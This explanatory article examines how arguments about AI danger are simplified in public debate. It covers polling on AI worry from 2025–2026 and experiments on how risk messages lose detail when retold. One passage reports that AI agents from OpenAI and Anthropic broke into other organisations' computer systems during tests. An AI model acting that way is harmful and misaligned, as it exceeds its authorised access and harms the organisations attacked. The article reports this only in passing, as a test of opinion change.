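# How the public understands arguments about AI danger, and why calls for control and regulation tend to prevail

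## What is the claim about public debate on AI danger?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of widespread public debate after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers, executives, campaigners and politicians have since disagreed about how dangerous AI is and what governments should do about it. Some of the harms they discuss, such as lost jobs, fraud and harm to children, are proximate, meaning that people can see them now or expect them soon in their own lives. Others are more remote and far larger. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. One route to it is loss of control, when AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.

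Some people who agree on little else make the same claim about public debate on AI danger. They say that those who warn about AI usually make a careful, heavily qualified case, but the public hears that AI is dangerous and that someone must control it. In their account, politicians then write rules that suit the firms already at the top.

### A careful argument and its short version

A qualified danger argument is a case for concern about AI that depends on stated conditions, probabilities and limits. A typical one has six parts:

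1. Developers may build AI systems much more capable than today's.
2. Present training methods may give those systems goals that nobody intended, because training rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainers, and that is not always the behaviour they want.
3. Experts dispute how probable a disaster is.
4. The harm depends on how people use the systems: for which tasks, with what access and under whose supervision.
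5. Some precautions, such as outside testing before release, would reduce the danger.
6. Some precautions would concentrate power, for example by leaving only a few companies able to build the most capable systems.

The short version, which the public supposedly hears, is that AI is dangerous and someone must control it. This version states possibilities as facts. It leaves out the dispute over how likely the dangers are and how they depend on the way AI is used. It also simplifies the fifth part from "some precautions would help" to "someone must take charge", and drops the sixth part, that a precaution can concentrate power. This last omission matters most for the rest of the claim, because listeners who never hear about that risk have no reason to ask who gains power from a precaution.

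### The four links

The claim has four steps: arguments about AI danger lose their qualifications in public debate, what remains becomes a demand for control, that demand shapes law, and the law favours established firms (companies that already hold a large share of the market when lawmakers make a rule).

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who is responsible and what to do about it. The control-and-regulation frame presents AI as a danger that an authority must keep under human control by enforcing rules. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. It differs from how worried they say they are, since someone can tell a pollster that AI alarms her without letting it affect her vote. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, over the public.

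| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The qualifications drop out | People who read a full argument retell it without its conditions and probabilities | People keep the main conditions, or supply sensible ones of their own |
| What remains becomes a demand for control | People who take in only the danger want more control than people who take in the whole argument | The short version leaves people resigned or indifferent, or the full argument produces just as much support for rules |
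| The demand shapes law | Rules pass where the issue has high salience, and their content matches what the public asked for | Large majorities want rules for years and lawmakers pass none, or the content follows other pressures |
| The law favours established firms | Small developers bear heavier costs relative to their size, and the leaders' position strengthens | Laws exempt small developers, or the leaders carry most of the cost |

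Widespread support for AI rules would not by itself confirm the claim, because a listener who remembers all six parts of the argument may well want rules. The fifth part is a reason for them. A law that favours large firms would not be enough to confirm the claim either. Large firms might get such a law by lobbying while the public paid no attention, and then public misunderstanding would not explain the law.

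The whole chain is also less likely to hold than any one of its links. If, for illustration, each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding when the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

Advocates of regulation also rely on the middle step of this chain, in which public opinion influences policy. They see this influence as democracy at work, while critics fear that it distorts policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to talk about AI risk to mobilise the public, assumes that policymakers in democracies respond to the public and concludes that its recommended strategy creates the conditions for regulatory change.

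### How the claim arose, 2019 to 2023

The pattern first drew wide notice in a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word of a text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one because it worried that people might use such models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It also listed good uses, conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, and called the decision an experiment, adding that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

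Little of this reached the headlines. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a digital-rights group, cited one that read "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The Next Web, a technology news site, judged that the general public probably still believed OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release, when the company had only been unsure whether it was safe. This is a journalist's guess, not based on a poll, but it describes the headlines accurately. The site also partly blamed OpenAI for sending reporters an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so readers could hardly be expected to separate the two.

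Critics accused OpenAI of self-interest within a day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that many academics in the field saw no reason for the secrecy except a wish for media attention. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later described the same suspicion among machine-learning researchers, but found that people working on AI policy had mostly welcomed the decision as a start on norms for publishing risky research. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Solaiman and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, presented this staged release as a way to allow time between steps to weigh risks and benefits. Law played little part in the episode, though OpenAI suggested that governments consider monitoring AI's effects on society more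 systematically, and added in a footnote that politicians might consider penalties for misusing such systems.

Four years later the requests were larger. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter explicitly limited this request: "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". But its signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, along with new regulators, tracking of large stores of computing power, audits and liability for harm. Readers who concluded that the signatories wanted regulation were right, which complicates the idea that the public adds the demand for control by itself.

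The limit was left out at least once, at a United States Senate subcommittee hearing on AI on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Josh Hawley described the letter as a call for a six-month moratorium "on any further AI development". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed it, told him that this was not quite correct and that the pause applied only to systems like a future GPT-5. Hawley included the limit in his next question. One senator's mistake is weak evidence about the public, but the exchange shows that a single correction can restore a dropped qualification.

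Most of the six-part argument came up at that hearing. Marcus thought that machines able to improve themselves substantially might be two years away or twenty. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for different rules for different uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already argued in Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, that the benefits of the tools his company had released vastly outweighed the risks, but that regulation was still essential. He suggested licensing for models above a certain level of capability, and in the same session warned against burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not.

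Marcus also told the senators about regulatory capture, and described rules under which "we just keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, said he worried that rules could help big firms get bigger. Hawley said federal agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting injured people sue instead. So American lawmakers heard the sixth part of the argument, the one most conspicuously missing from the short version, in their first prominent discussion of the subject.

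Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement includes no probability, mechanism or policy. The organisers, rather than reporters, left these out, and they did so deliberately. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble in which they explained that a succinct statement would make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. The headline of the Center's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which turns a comparison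 of priorities into something close to a comparison of sizes.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence, and examined why others did not. Of those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them said it might do other harm. Others thought AI was not yet a threat but could become one, or ranked other dangers higher. The sentence itself made no such distinctions, so these answers count against the claim that the public can grasp only a crude version of the argument.

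By then critics were making two accusations that are easily confused. The first was that fear helps sell AI products. Brian Merchant made it in a 31 March column, the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), and the newspaper's *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated his argument that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. The second was that fear helps companies win favourable rules, and only this accusation is part of the four-link claim. In *Prominent AI leaders*, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the extinction campaign might be connected with executives' calls for regulation. His only evidence was that the Center's funding was opaque and that social media companies had previously asked for regulation and then taken part in discussions about it.

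The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the second accusation in a June 2023 essay. He borrowed a comparison with the American ban on alcohol, in which sincere "Baptists" wanted the ban on moral grounds and "Bootleggers" stood to get rich from illegal liquor (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen argued that the people who sincerely fear disaster from AI are the Baptists, and that the Bootleggers tend to get what they want, which is "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

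Some critics suspected that a pause would instead help the market leader's rivals. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* objected that a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would let them catch up with OpenAI. Altman told the Senate that the open letter calling for the pause was framed wrongly, and executives of the major AI companies had not signed it. By November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety, the argument about regulatory capture was common enough for Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* to answer it directly. The newsletter replied that some safety rules are only meant to improve safety, and that even challengers to the big firms were asking governments to intervene.

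### The camps and what they fear

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divides the people in the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", and suggests telling them apart by whether they talk about safety, ethics or security. Those three words are more neutral names for the groups. People who think the danger is exaggerated form a fourth group.

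Members of the safety camp, who take existential risk seriously, fear that the public will stop listening. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warns that forceful, detailed argument is a poor way to persuade people. Its example is climate change, where half of the American public grew more sceptical as the evidence and expert opinion converged. On this view, the worst misunderstanding would be a partisan one, in which believing in the danger marks a person as belonging to one political side.

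The ethics camp argues that the warnings mislead people. DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded to the pause letter within days. It argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, trust what it produces and blame the machine for harm that its builders caused. DAIR wanted more regulation, aimed at transparency and the treatment of workers. An essay in Scientific American similarly argued that AI companies' talk of existential risk misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. These critics expect fear to help the leading firms avoid the regulation they need, which is nearly the reverse of Andreessen's complaint that frightened voters will give those firms the rules they want.

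People in the security camp often use a race frame, which presents AI as a contest that a country must win, usually against China. They worry that alarm at home will slow their own side. At the Senate hearing, Blumenthal opposed an outright stop because adversaries were moving ahead, and Altman said one danger of a new agency was that it might slow American industry and let China advance faster. Schneier on Security adds that some who argue this way have genuine concerns about national security, while others have money at stake.

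The sceptics see a moral panic, a phrase Andreessen used. His firm invests in start-ups that costly rules might hurt, so he, like Altman, has an interest in the position he argues for. Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, raised a later and narrower worry in his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. Ng respects people who sincerely expect extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* studies which framing of AI risk will mobilise the public, on the stated grounds that the risks are real and call for sensible policy.

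## How worried is the public about AI, and about what?

Each of these camps assumes either that the public has panicked, that it will soon stop listening, or that it fears the wrong things. Polls can partly test these assumptions. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI worries them, but their specific worries are harder to establish because the figures depend heavily on how the question is worded.

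### The latest polls

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government's approach to AI to keep the technology under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Roughly half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

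The question about human control was easy to agree with because respondents could call every aim highly important without giving anything up. Most of them also said this of limiting environmental harm and of economic growth. "Human control" is also broad enough that someone who fears a machine uprising and someone who wants a doctor to check an AI system's diagnosis can both call it highly important. The 8 in 10 figure is good evidence that few Americans are indifferent to human control, but it reveals little about what they think would go wrong without it.

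In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos published in October, 57% of respondents called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Respondents were less negative about its effect on themselves, with 50% calling it good for them and 49% bad. A survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) had found a similar gap in October 2025, when 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American.

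Young adults are the most negative about AI, which is evidence against the idea that worry comes from older people who find new technology confusing. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 53% of those under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or more. Familiarity may still reduce worry, since 34% of heavy AI users expected a negative effect, compared with 46% of people who did not use it at all. But people who already liked AI were presumably more likely to become heavy users.

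Worry is also common outside the United States. In May 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* found that seven in ten people in the UK worried about AI's economic effects. Six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest.

### Worry when asked, unprompted answers and rank

News reports often use "concern about AI" for three different measurements. Some polls name a danger and ask how much it worries respondents. Others ask an open question and record whether respondents mention AI, or which of its harms they mention. A third kind has respondents rank AI against other issues, which is the best guide to its salience. Someone can say they are very worried about a danger the pollster names, yet never mention AI in answer to an open question.

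Pollsters have asked about the risk of human extinction in many ways, which makes it a good test. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The poll's headline combines these into 73%. But a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be concerned about it, and the wording "could potentially" makes it easier for her to say so.

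Questions about likelihood produce lower numbers. Public First, a research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. As The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, close to the 37% who chose one of Public First's top two answers. These results suggest that about a third of Americans think the danger is large.

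Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk, depending on the country. Between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12% called destruction almost certain, so Americans were more likely than most to give that answer.

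The numbers fall much further when the question does not mention AI. Rethink Priorities asked British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. It estimated that 9% named AI, compared with 10% for natural disasters, 37% for pandemics, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 58% for climate change. Offering a list can remind people of AI, but it does not always produce a high figure. When the polling company YouGov asked Britons in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes from a list, only 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence". YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that the share rose by 10 points in 2023, and linked the rise to ChatGPT and to warnings such as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

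| What people did | Place and date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | 63% | The Blaze |
| Saw a high risk of human extinction from AI's growth | US, October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
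| Thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | 17% | The Blaze |
| Named AI, without prompting, among three likely causes of extinction | UK, before the 2026 polls | 9% | Rethink Priorities |

The British survey is older than the others, so some of the gap between its 9% and the other results may reflect a change in opinion. Change over time cannot explain the spread in the American results, which range from 17% to 73% within about a month. Selected figures from this table could be used to portray the public as either terrified or calm.

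There is less evidence on how AI ranks among voters' concerns. Rethink Priorities ranked it against other threats to the species, not against issues such as prices or health care. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll that made people choose their biggest concern, and 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. More than half therefore chose a concern about the power supply, which relates more to the data centres that run AI systems than to what the systems might do. Pollsters who discussed the issue for The Argument, a political magazine, did not seem to think that AI was near the top of voters' concerns yet. One said he feared it would take a crisis to change that.

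### What people mean by "dangerous"

Extinction ranked last among the five risks reported from the ABC poll. Hacking of secure computer systems ranked first, with 73% considering it a high risk, followed by the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). Other polls also find concern about jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans concerned that AI may take jobs but optimistic about scientific advances.

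The answer about decisions describes a loss of control very different from the one AI safety researchers discuss. Many people seem to worry that humans will willingly and gradually hand over their judgement. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from New Mexico whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, thought AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections. Someone with this fear could say that AI must stay under human control without having a rogue machine in mind.

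When Quinnipiac asked Americans which threat to humanity worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The majority view is fairly close to the fourth part of the careful argument, that harm depends on how people use AI. But respondents had to choose between the options, and many may fear both.

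Interviews without a fixed list of harms gave similar results. YouGov used an AI interviewer to talk to people about AI, then grouped what they brought up. In Britain, 32% of those interviewed mentioned misuse and online harms such as fraud, scams and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), while 26% mentioned ethics, fairness and social impact. In the American interviews, the second most common topic was whether people could trust information, including worries about accuracy, bias and fake media. These people knew that the interview was about AI, so their answers show which dangers come to mind first when they think about AI, but not how often they think about it.

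YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18% of Britons thought first of risks to human survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. The poll was taken in the week of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, when newspapers were full of warnings about the end of humanity. The figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked, so months of such warnings had apparently not changed what most people associated with AI.

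Films still give people a ready picture of the larger danger. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press about *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that people relate to it. He gave no reason why machines would do this. The careful argument requires only a capable system with goals that nobody intended, which is much harder to picture than robots that hate humans. Pollsters have sometimes encouraged the film version. YouGov's list of extinction causes offered "robots/artificial intelligence" as a single answer, so respondents couldn't choose one without the other.

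Theusch's main worry, however, was his job. He imagined driverless trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night. He also said there was nothing he could do to control AI, which sounds more like resignation than a demand for rules. One interview cannot represent the country, but it shows how a person can draw on a film to talk about extinction and still be more frightened by what could happen to his own working life.

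In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research on reasoning and decisions, asked Americans about 16 AI concerns. They worried least, by a wide margin, about the possibility that AI systems suffer. Clearer Thinking suggests that many people find conscious AI implausible or do not think it would matter morally. This is weak evidence against DAIR's worry that dramatic warnings lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, though people can doubt that a machine suffers and still imagine that it has plans.

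### Did the break-ins of 2026 change opinion?

Starting in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Some people expect the public to take AI danger seriously only after a shock, and these disclosures offered a chance to check that. If the disclosures changed minds, people's answers to the same survey questions should differ before and after them.

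The best match is a question Quinnipiac has asked three times, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm and 38% more good, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025). By March 2026 the share expecting more harm was 55%, as The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported from a sample of 1,397 adults. In late September, after the disclosures, it was 53%. The March figure alone has a sampling error of more than two points, so the small drop could be chance. The large rise came before the break-ins became public.

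Other polling series also show worry rising earlier. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to its 2023 level. (Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did.) In the last full week of June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern had kept rising among young adults, as had worry about job losses. When the medical research advocacy group Research!America (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about AI, the share choosing the one about significant risks, such as lost jobs and privacy, grew from about 33% to 49% between 2020 and 2026.

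Answers about the pace of development also show no jump after July. A Fox News poll in January found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% in a poll for The Economist on 9–11 May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. These pollsters use different samples and wording, so comparing their figures can't reliably show a fall or a rise. YouGov's own results moved in the spring without a comparable incident. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks after the May poll, the share of independents answering "too fast" was 10 points lower.

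Some evidence points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll from 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar rise in concern in the UK. However, both polls followed a burst of public warnings. Current and former Anthropic employees had said that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. A September poll cannot separate the effect of the break-ins from the effect of those warnings. Separating them would require asking the same question in June, in August and again after the warnings, but Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI are rare and that most surveys capture a single moment.

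So the break-ins did not visibly change what Americans expect AI to do to their daily lives. They may have increased worry about catastrophe, the fear most directly related to them. People who already expected AI to be harmful may simply have seen the news as confirmation.

The clearest change may be that worry about AI now divides more along political lines. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison said AI had not polarised Americans, and Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. In YouGov's early May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. In AP-NORC's September poll the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22. Some of that difference could come from the change of pollster, but YouGov has found a similar divergence in its own polling. According to its *Liberals are increasingly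 likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

This is an early sign of the partisan split that the safety camp fears, and President Donald Trump's description of the warnings as a "hoax" is unlikely to narrow it. But the two sides do not yet differ on every answer. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The next answer down, a significant risk, was chosen by 26% of voters on the left and 17% of those on the right.

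## What is lost when a detailed argument is retold?

Few people who answer these polls are likely to have read a research paper about AI risk. Most have probably come across the argument in a news report, a social media post or a conversation, after several other people had shortened it. According to the four-link claim, the argument loses its qualifications as it is retold. In experiments on how people pass on information about other risks, detail disappears quickly, and reassuring statements usually disappear faster than alarming ones. These results support part of the claim, but they give much less reason to think that what remains is a demand for control.

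### From a paper to a conversation

Suppose a researcher publishes a paper that sets out the whole six-part argument. The paper has room for every condition, although its abstract may leave some out. The writer of her university's press release leads with the broadest conclusion to interest reporters. An editor then has about ten words for a headline. Someone shares the headline online with a comment, which may be all her friends read. One of them brings it up at dinner, from memory, and repeats the parts that struck him. Each person has less space than the one before and usually works only from the previous version, so later versions rarely restore a condition that someone has dropped.

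Even research on retelling can change when it is retold. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, studied how 154 people passed on information about nuclear power and food additives. They cautioned that both topics were already widely discussed, so some of the effect might have happened before the experiment began. The University of Warwick's press release (2018) quoted a much broader conclusion, that "society is an amplifier for risk", and presented the research as explaining why the world looks increasingly threatening while real threats decline. It also said that information becomes more resistant to correction the more people share it. But in the experiment, rereading the original articles made people's messages more accurate, though no less negative.

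Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected British headlines about AI, including the Telegraph's "AI threatens ‘significant harm’, admits chatbot boss". The text that followed reported that OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, had urged American senators to regulate AI amid a risk of catastrophe. The headline leaves out Altman's points about AI's benefits and the burden of rules on smaller companies, and keeps something very close to the short version of the argument.

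Reporters may have little chance to restore such points. Roe and Perkins cite the media researcher J. Scott Brennen, who argued in a 2018 analysis of 760 British articles that headlines about AI products often come from press releases because newsrooms employ fewer specialist journalists.

### The social amplification of risk

The best-known theory of this process comes from Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They wanted to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm and heavy economic losses. In their account, everyone who passes on information about a risk acts as an "amplification station", including scientists, public agencies, reporters, campaigners and friends. Each person ignores most of the incoming information, interprets the rest with mental shortcuts, attaches values to it, compares the result with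 what peers think, and then passes on a new message.

Kasperson and colleagues picked out four features of information that affect how strongly people react:

- Volume: heavy coverage can raise alarm even when it is accurate and balanced, because reassurance may not cancel out fear. They quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.
- Dispute: when experts argue in public, people start to doubt that anyone understands the hazard.
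- Drama: during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor frightened people around the world.
- Symbols: some words call up an image regardless of what the speaker meant, as nuclear energy calls up mushroom clouds. For AI, the image is often *The Terminator*.

The third part of the careful argument is that experts disagree about how probable a disaster is. A writer may include this as a reason for calm, but even if it is retold in the same words, a listener can take it to mean that the experts don't know what they are doing.

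Public reactions can also spread beyond the original event. Kasperson and colleagues thought radiation from the Three Mile Island accident was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power worldwide. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French rivals celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of Vacherin from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

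Despite the word "amplification", the theory also covers risks that people play down. Its examples include smoking, radon gas in houses and driving without a seat belt. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025), a study of 20 years of American risk news, likewise treats the media as able to dampen a risk as well as intensify it.

This breadth makes the theory hard to test. Kasperson and colleagues expected a small accident in an unfamiliar system to cause more alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because the accident suggests that nobody has the system under control. The AI break-ins of July 2026 fit that description well, but Americans' expectations about AI in daily life did not visibly change afterwards. The theory can also explain this result, as a case of people playing a risk down, so it did not predict either outcome. Its originators called it a "fledgling conceptual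 framework" and left open whether it would ever predict particular public responses. An essay from the James Hutton Institute adds that the theory has never made clear whether the risk itself grows or the noise about it does.

### What people pass on

Laboratory experiments can test the narrower idea that messages about risk change in a regular way as people repeat them. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* with triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial chemical that their participants knew almost nothing about. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers ran 15 chains, recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces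 of information through them.

Most pieces of information disappeared as they were passed from person to person. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces, of which 13 reached the second person and 3 reached the last, all 3 distorted. People also added 7 new pieces, and 2 survived to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two exchanges. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step.

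The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the start, and 87% was missing by the tenth person. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage. This suggests that retelling alone doesn't lead the whole public to the same short version. If AI arguments behave like arguments about triclosan, separate groups of friends should arrive at quite different simplifications, unless something they all see, such as a headline, keeps their versions similar.

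The tone of the messages changed more predictably than their content. Moussaïd and colleagues counted sentences that presented triclosan as dangerous and sentences that presented it as safe or well controlled. Both became rarer, but the curves they fitted to the counts imply that between the first and tenth positions, the number of alarming sentences fell to about 24% of its initial level and the number of reassuring ones to about 11%. People who thought triclosan risky tended to filter out the reassuring statements, while those who thought it fairly safe tended to filter out the alarming ones.

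Listeners then moved towards the tone of what they heard. In the researchers' model, a person's new level of concern, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

new concern = old concern + 0.45 × (share of alarming statements − old concern),

where the share leaves out neutral statements. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% alarming moves to 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.58. She then passes on a message that fits her new view. When the researchers simulated a group of people who were all highly concerned from the start, even a perfectly neutral message turned alarming as it travelled, and in the long run it had no effect on what the group believed. Since most Americans already tell pollsters that AI worries them, a balanced account of AI risk might do the same. That is an extrapolation from a simulation, and real groups hold more varied opinions than this one did.

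Jagiello and Hills expected alarm to build up faster in retelling for a "dread" risk, one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Loss of control over AI, as safety researchers describe it, would fit this definition. To test this, seven chains of people passed on written messages about nuclear power, which people dread, and seven did so about food additives, which they dread less. Each set of starting articles contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements. At each step, 37% of the statements about nuclear power and 35% of those about food additives disappeared.

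Over the whole experiment, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills concluded that dread speeds up the change. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because a direct comparison found no significant difference in how the two topics changed along the chains. However, with only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

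The study also tested a remedy by splitting each chain into two branches after the fifth person. In one branch, the sixth person read the original articles along with the latest message. These readers distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the branch without the articles, and added many more new statements. Their messages about nuclear power were not significantly less negative, though the comparison again involved only seven messages on each side. People who already knew more about a topic did change their minds less when they received a negative message.

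Neither experiment involved AI, and other work suggests that alarm does not always spread more easily than reassurance. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals while a simulated disaster might or might not be coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round when a disaster was coming, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. These participants were deciding whether they were in danger at that moment, whereas the people in the chains were discussing a hazard in general. Someone who repeats an argument about future AI is more like the people in the chains.

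### The arithmetic of three retellings

An argument with six parts can lose most of them in a few retellings. Suppose each part has a 0.7 chance of surviving one retelling, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving three retellings is then 0.7³ = 0.343, so on average about two of the six parts remain. The chance that all six survive is 0.343⁶, or about 1 in 600.

The survival rate of 0.7 is an assumption, but the experiments suggest it is reasonable. Jagiello and Hills found an average loss of 36%, which gives a survival rate of 0.64, and the later exchanges in the triclosan chains give 0.8.

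| Chance that a part survives one retelling | Chance that it survives three | Parts left on average | Chance that all six survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.262 | 1.6 | 0.03% |
| 0.70 | 0.343 | 2.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.80 | 0.512 | 3.1 | 1.8% |

In practice, losses are linked because the parts of an argument depend on one another. Someone who has forgotten the danger is unlikely to remember the precautions against it. A hurried speaker may drop all the conditions together, while a careful one may keep them all. Linked losses don't change the average number of parts that survive, but they make it more likely that the whole argument does. If all six parts always survived or disappeared together, the whole argument would survive 34.3% of the time.

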